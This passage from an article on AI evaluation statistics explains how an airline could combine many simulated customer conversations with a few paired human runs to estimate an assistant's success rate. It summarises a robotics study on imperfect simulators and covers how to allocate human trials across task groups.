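variance = Var(*s*) / *N* + Var(*h* − *s*) / *n*

For results that are either 0 or 1, Var(*s*) is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the simulated success rate. Var(*h* − *s*) is the share of pairs that disagree minus the square of the average difference. The average difference of −13 points can arise in several ways, and two of them lead to very different results.

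| | Simulated customers and people disagree on 23 of 100 tasks | They disagree on 13 of 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant succeeds only with the simulated customer | 18 | 13 |
| Assistant succeeds only with the person | 5 | 0 |
| Variance from the 1,000 simulated runs | 0.00017 | 0.00017 |
| Variance from the 100 pairs | 0.00213 | 0.00113 |
| Total variance | 0.00230 | 0.00130 |
| 95% margin of error | ±9.4 points | ±7.1 points |
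| Number of human runs that would be as precise | 100 | 177 |

Without any simulation, 100 human runs with a 64% success rate have a variance of 0.64 × 0.36 / 100, which is also 0.00230. The airline's 1,100 simulated runs therefore add no precision if the human and simulated results disagree on 23 tasks. If they disagree on 13, all in the same direction, the combined result is as precise as one from 177 human runs.

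More simulated runs would help little in the poor case. Even with unlimited simulated runs, the results would be only as informative as about 108 human runs in the first case and 204 in the second, because the error from the 100 pairs remains.

### When the correction is worth the money

Simulation improves the estimate only if Var(*h* − *s*) is smaller than Var(*h*). If the human and simulated results have about the same variance, their correlation must be above 0.5. A simulator can have the right success rate and still fail this condition. Suppose the assistant had a 65% chance of success on every task, with both people and simulated customers. The two results would disagree on about 45% of pairs by chance, and the simulated result on a task would not help predict the result with a person. Simulation helps when some tasks are harder than others and the simulated results show which.

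The airline can reduce the random part of the disagreement by running each task several times with a simulated customer and using the average as *s*. The extra runs cost little, and a success rate such as 90% or 20% predicts the result with a person better than a single success or failure does.

The airline can also give the simulator less weight. If it multiplies every *s* by one half in the case with 23 disagreements, the estimate becomes 39% + (64% − 38.5%) = 64.5%. This estimate is about as precise as one from 127 human runs, instead of 100. The airline should choose the weight from earlier data, because choosing it to fit the same 100 pairs can make the margin of error look smaller than it is.

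Adding simulated runs saves more money when people's time is expensive. At $0.61 for a simulated conversation and $11 for a human one, 1,100 simulated runs and 100 human ones cost about $1,770, while 177 human runs cost about $1,950. The airline would save only about 9%, provided the simulator is good. If each human run took a specialist two hours at $150 an hour, the same combination would cost about $30,700 instead of $53,100.

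The correction applies to only one version of the assistant, because a change that helps people may make little difference to simulated customers. The airline could reuse the old difference of 13 points to decide which versions to examine more closely, but it would need new pairs to estimate a new version's success rate.

Any fault in the scorer also affects the result. If the program that checks the bookings accepts a flight without wheelchair space, it will do so for both volunteers and simulated customers, so the difference between their scores will not reveal the mistake. The same formula can correct for this if *s* is the program's score and *h* is an experienced employee's judgment of the same conversation. In software, *h* could be a maintainer's decision about a fix that the tests have already scored.

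### Sixty real trials with a robot arm

Robotics researchers have a strong reason to use such corrections, because someone has to put every object back by hand after each real trial. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested two control programs for a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down elsewhere. They trained one program on 200 demonstrations with a single tomato. The other was π₀, a general-purpose robot model, which they trained further on seven objects.

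The researchers collected about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a digital model of each from one photograph. They also took more than 2,100 digital objects from existing collections. They copied the robot, cameras, table and background into the simulator as closely as they could. The robot scored 0 if it failed to grasp the object, 0.5 if it only grasped it and 1 if it completed the task.

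Each comparison used 60 randomly chosen pairs of real and simulated trials. For each real trial, the researchers ran the simulation from 20 slightly different starting points and averaged the results to reduce random disagreement.

| | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Program trained on the tomato | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| π₀, object in one of four positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
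| π₀, object in one of three positions | −0.05 | None |

The last two rows come from the same robot, program and simulator. The simulator correctly predicted that the fourth position would be much harder than the others. When the researchers left that position out, the remaining variation in the real scores came from subtle differences that the simulator couldn't reproduce. A simulator can therefore be useful for a mixed set of tasks but not for a set of similar ones, so a team has to measure the correlation again whenever it changes the set.

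For the program trained on the tomato, 700 extra simulated objects narrowed the average 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. With π₀ and four positions, the benefit levelled off after about 500 extra simulations. These results come from a variant of the formula that also counts the paired simulations in the simulated average. Intervals narrowed more slowly with the version in the airline example, because the researchers had to calculate a separate interval for each of its two parts and add them.

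Badithela and colleagues calculated intervals that stay valid with small samples. They also tried a related method that adjusts the simulator's weight based on the observed correlation. They tested this method in a comparison between two simulators, where they had a good estimate of the true answer, and found that its intervals could become less reliable as they added simulations.

The main method's guarantee assumes that the real and digital objects come from the same population, which was only approximately true. The researchers removed digital objects with no counterpart among the real ones, such as plates, but the rest still came from other collections. An airline that drew its simulated tasks from a language model and its human tasks from real chats would have a worse version of the same problem. It should draw both from one pool and assign tasks to the paired set at random.

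### Which tasks people should repeat

A random sample is the right place to start, because the airline doesn't yet know where its simulator goes wrong. After the first hundred pairs, it can divide the tasks into groups and give people more of the tasks on which their results are hard to predict. For a fixed number of human runs, the most precise estimate comes from making the number in each group proportional to

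*w* × √Var(*h* − *s*)

where *w* is the group's share of all tasks and the variance is the one within the group.

In a hypothetical test, 70% of the tasks are simple rebookings. On 5% of these, the assistant succeeds with the simulated customer but fails with the person, and on the rest the two results match. The other 30% of tasks involve wheelchairs, families or several connections. The assistant succeeds only with the simulated customer on 30% of these, and only with the person on 10%. The formula assigns 46 of the next 100 human runs to the simple tasks and 54 to the complicated ones. Splitting the runs 70/30, to match the mix of tasks, would take about 128 runs to estimate the correction with the same precision.

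The airline then has to weight each group's results by its true share of tasks. The average difference is −5 points for simple tasks and −20 for complicated ones, so the overall difference is 0.7 × (−5) + 0.3 × (−20) = −9.5 points. Averaging the 100 results without weighting would give about −13, because complicated tasks make up more than half of the sample. The airline also needs some human runs in every group, or it will have no evidence about the error in that group.

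Badithela and colleagues suggest that future work could direct real trials to the areas where simulation and reality differ most. But a large gap alone doesn't justify many trials. If people always failed at a kind of task that simulated customers always completed, a few runs would establish the difference. Trials with people are more useful where people sometimes do better than the simulation and sometimes worse, for reasons nobody can yet predict.

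Testers looking for faults should select cases differently than they would to estimate a success rate. Good candidates are tasks that every simulated customer fails, tasks on which two simulated customers disagree, and conversations in which the scorer and the customer reach opposite verdicts. OpenAI chose the problems for its SWE-bench audit this way and found many faults, but did not learn how common they were in the whole set. The airline should report such runs separately from the random sample.

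It should also replace some of the paired tasks before each release. Developers fix the failures they have read about, so the assistant will improve faster on those tasks than on the ones passengers bring. People should try every kind of task in which a mistake could strand someone who can't travel alone, even if such tasks are too rare to affect the average.
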